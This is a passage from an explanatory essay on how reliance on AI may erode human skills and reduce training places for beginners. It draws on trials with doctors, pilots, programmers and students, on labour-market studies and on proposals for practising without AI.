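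Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other patients, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the loss may disappear once doctors stop using the software. That would not help a hospital that plans to keep using it, because its doctors have to notice the software's mistakes while relying on it.

Airline pilots have relied on automation for much longer. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Even pilots who said they rarely practised could still handle the aircraft well. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as tracking their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. The trouble with failed instruments is worrying because recognising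 them is a form of checking. But the experiment did not follow pilots over time, so it cannot show how much skill they had lost.

### Beginners who never learn

The evidence on beginners is stronger, because researchers can decide at random who gets AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a software library that none of them had used. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

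The programmers with the assistant scored about four points lower on the 27-point quiz and were not significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill a checker needs most. Programmers without the assistant had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves.

Scores also varied with how people used the assistant, though the groups were tiny. Four people who had it write everything averaged 39%, and four who repeatedly asked it to fix or verify their code averaged 24%. Seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%, close to the 67% Anthropic reports for people without AI. Two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood averaged 86%. Participants chose their own approach, so the high scorers may simply have been more curious. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it did not measure what a programmer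 would know after a year in a job.

*Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger trial, with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. PsyPost reports that about fifty mathematics classes took part in four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023. Some students practised with their notes and textbooks, some with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and some with a tutor version that gave hints instead of answers.

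During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those with only books, and students with the tutor version scored 127% higher. But on a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practiced with only books. The tutor version avoided most of this harm.

Still, students with the tutor version did no better in the exam than those with only books, even though they scored more than twice as high in practice. A school that looked only at practice scores would have judged both kinds of AI a great success. The trial also cannot show that withholding answers prevented the harm, because the tutor version included material from teachers too, as Knowledge at Wharton notes.

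In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI help available on request, and then alone again. They asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who had asked did worse once the help was removed. Some may have asked because they were already struggling. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that coding agents raise productivity but harm understanding.

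None of this proves that AI is eroding learning across society. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that experiments can measure what people can do without AI, but only on a small scale. Records of everyday AI use are far larger but do not show what users could do alone.

### Fewer beginners

A company that gives routine work to AI may hire fewer of the juniors who used to learn from it. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used American payroll records to show that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. There was no such fall among older workers in the same occupations.

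AI may not be the main reason. Interest rates rose in the same period, and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. The study accounts for shocks that hit a whole company, but a company might have cut junior programmers in particular because it had hired too many of them. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found no significant effect of chatbots on pay or hours in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark.

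If companies are hiring fewer juniors because of AI, they may not correct this themselves. A company that trains a junior pays for it now, but another company may hire her once she can check other people's work, so each company would prefer its competitors to do the training.

Universities have also reduced doctoral places. Park reports that George Washington University admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics in 2026, that Harvard cut its doctoral intake by more than half, and that Chicago announced a 30% reduction. He blames budget cuts, restructuring and the idea that there is no need to pay people to do mathematics if machines can do it.

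Most of Park's evidence is about money. George Washington University could fund only the students it already had. The US government had proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half. Congress eventually rejected most of the cut, but several universities froze hiring during the months of uncertainty. Park names no university that gave AI as its reason.

Koberda reports that Tsimerman, one of the nine mathematicians who verified the disproof of Erdős's conjecture, has stopped taking graduate students, and AI clearly influenced his decision. Tsimerman worries that a conventional research project begun now could prepare a student for a career that may no longer exist in recognisable form. Koberda also fears that talented students will not apply, in which case funding more places would not be enough.

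### Calculators, new skills and AI tutors

Many adults who have forgotten long division can still tell when a restaurant bill is wrong. Osano accepts that calculators did not cause the feared collapse in numeracy. It says this was because students learned the basics first, and because calculators could only calculate, so people still had to learn to set up problems and interpret the answers. AI can produce plausible work at every stage, and it often sounds just as confident when it is wrong. These differences make the calculator a poor reason for confidence about AI, but they do not show that AI will damage people's skills.

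People may also learn new ways of checking. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft about what AI let them do. About 45% described doing familiar work faster, 37% described work that had been beyond their reach, and 12% described new kinds of work, such as directing AI agents and building for them. They also reported learning new skills. But these are self-reports, and research that Osano cites finds only a weak link between how well people think they have understood technical material and how well they actually have.

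Jarred Sumner supervised the AI agents that translated Bun, which is a good example of the newer kind of checking. But he had created Bun, so his success does not show that someone who had only ever directed agents could have done the same.

AI can teach. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports a study of 274 people in which those who received mathematics help written by ChatGPT had learning gains of 17%, compared with about 2% for those without help. The difference in gains between ChatGPT's help and human tutors' help was not statistically significant. This is compatible with the Turkish results, since students can use the same model to understand a problem or to avoid thinking about it. At work, though, people mostly use AI to finish tasks.

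### Keeping the skill

Airlines already make pilots practise without automation. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed. US rules now require airline pilots to practise manual flying in a simulator, including with unreliable airspeed readings, so they have to use judgement as well as handle the controls. Much of this training is based on experience of accidents, and it is hard to say how much skill the training preserves.

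Koberda proposes that mathematics students do some of their training without AI and some with it. He would also give more weight to the oral defence of a thesis, where examiners could change an assumption and ask the student what fails. He cites a proposal by David Glickenstein that timed qualifying exams should normally be free of AI. A student who had only obtained a proof from a machine would struggle with either the defence or the exam.

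There is some evidence that tests without AI can identify people who have the skill. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice site that enforces no limit on AI, and matched them to the entrants in two supervised contests that ban it. The results suggest that the contests' qualifying rounds admit people who use AI alongside practice and screen out those who use it instead of practising. Such tests give students a reason to practise, though they do not teach the skill themselves.

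Supervision is important because people who are supposed to work without AI may use it anyway. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants in the no-AI group did so. In the next pilot, about 25% did, despite clearer warnings.

Osano would therefore move basic practice from homework into class, on paper and with little or no grading, so that students gain nothing by cheating. He says nobody has tested this proposal yet. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that feedback prompting people to reflect on their own thinking made them hand less of it to an AI assistant. This is promising, but people who rely less on AI do not necessarily become more skilled.

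None of these measures creates places for beginners. The American Mathematical Society set up $1 million in emergency grants for programmes that had lost federal money, a small sum compared with the cuts Park describes. Medicine in the United States has a more durable arrangement: Medicare, a public insurance programme, helps hospitals pay to train new doctors. Governments could do something similar for auditors or programmers, but somebody would have to decide how many are needed.

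Practising without AI can also harm the people who depend on the work. In the Norwegian trial, the less experienced doctors found polyps in about eight more patients per hundred when they used the software. A hospital that made them work without it every Friday might train them better but miss more polyps in that day's patients. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they could practise without it at little risk to patients.
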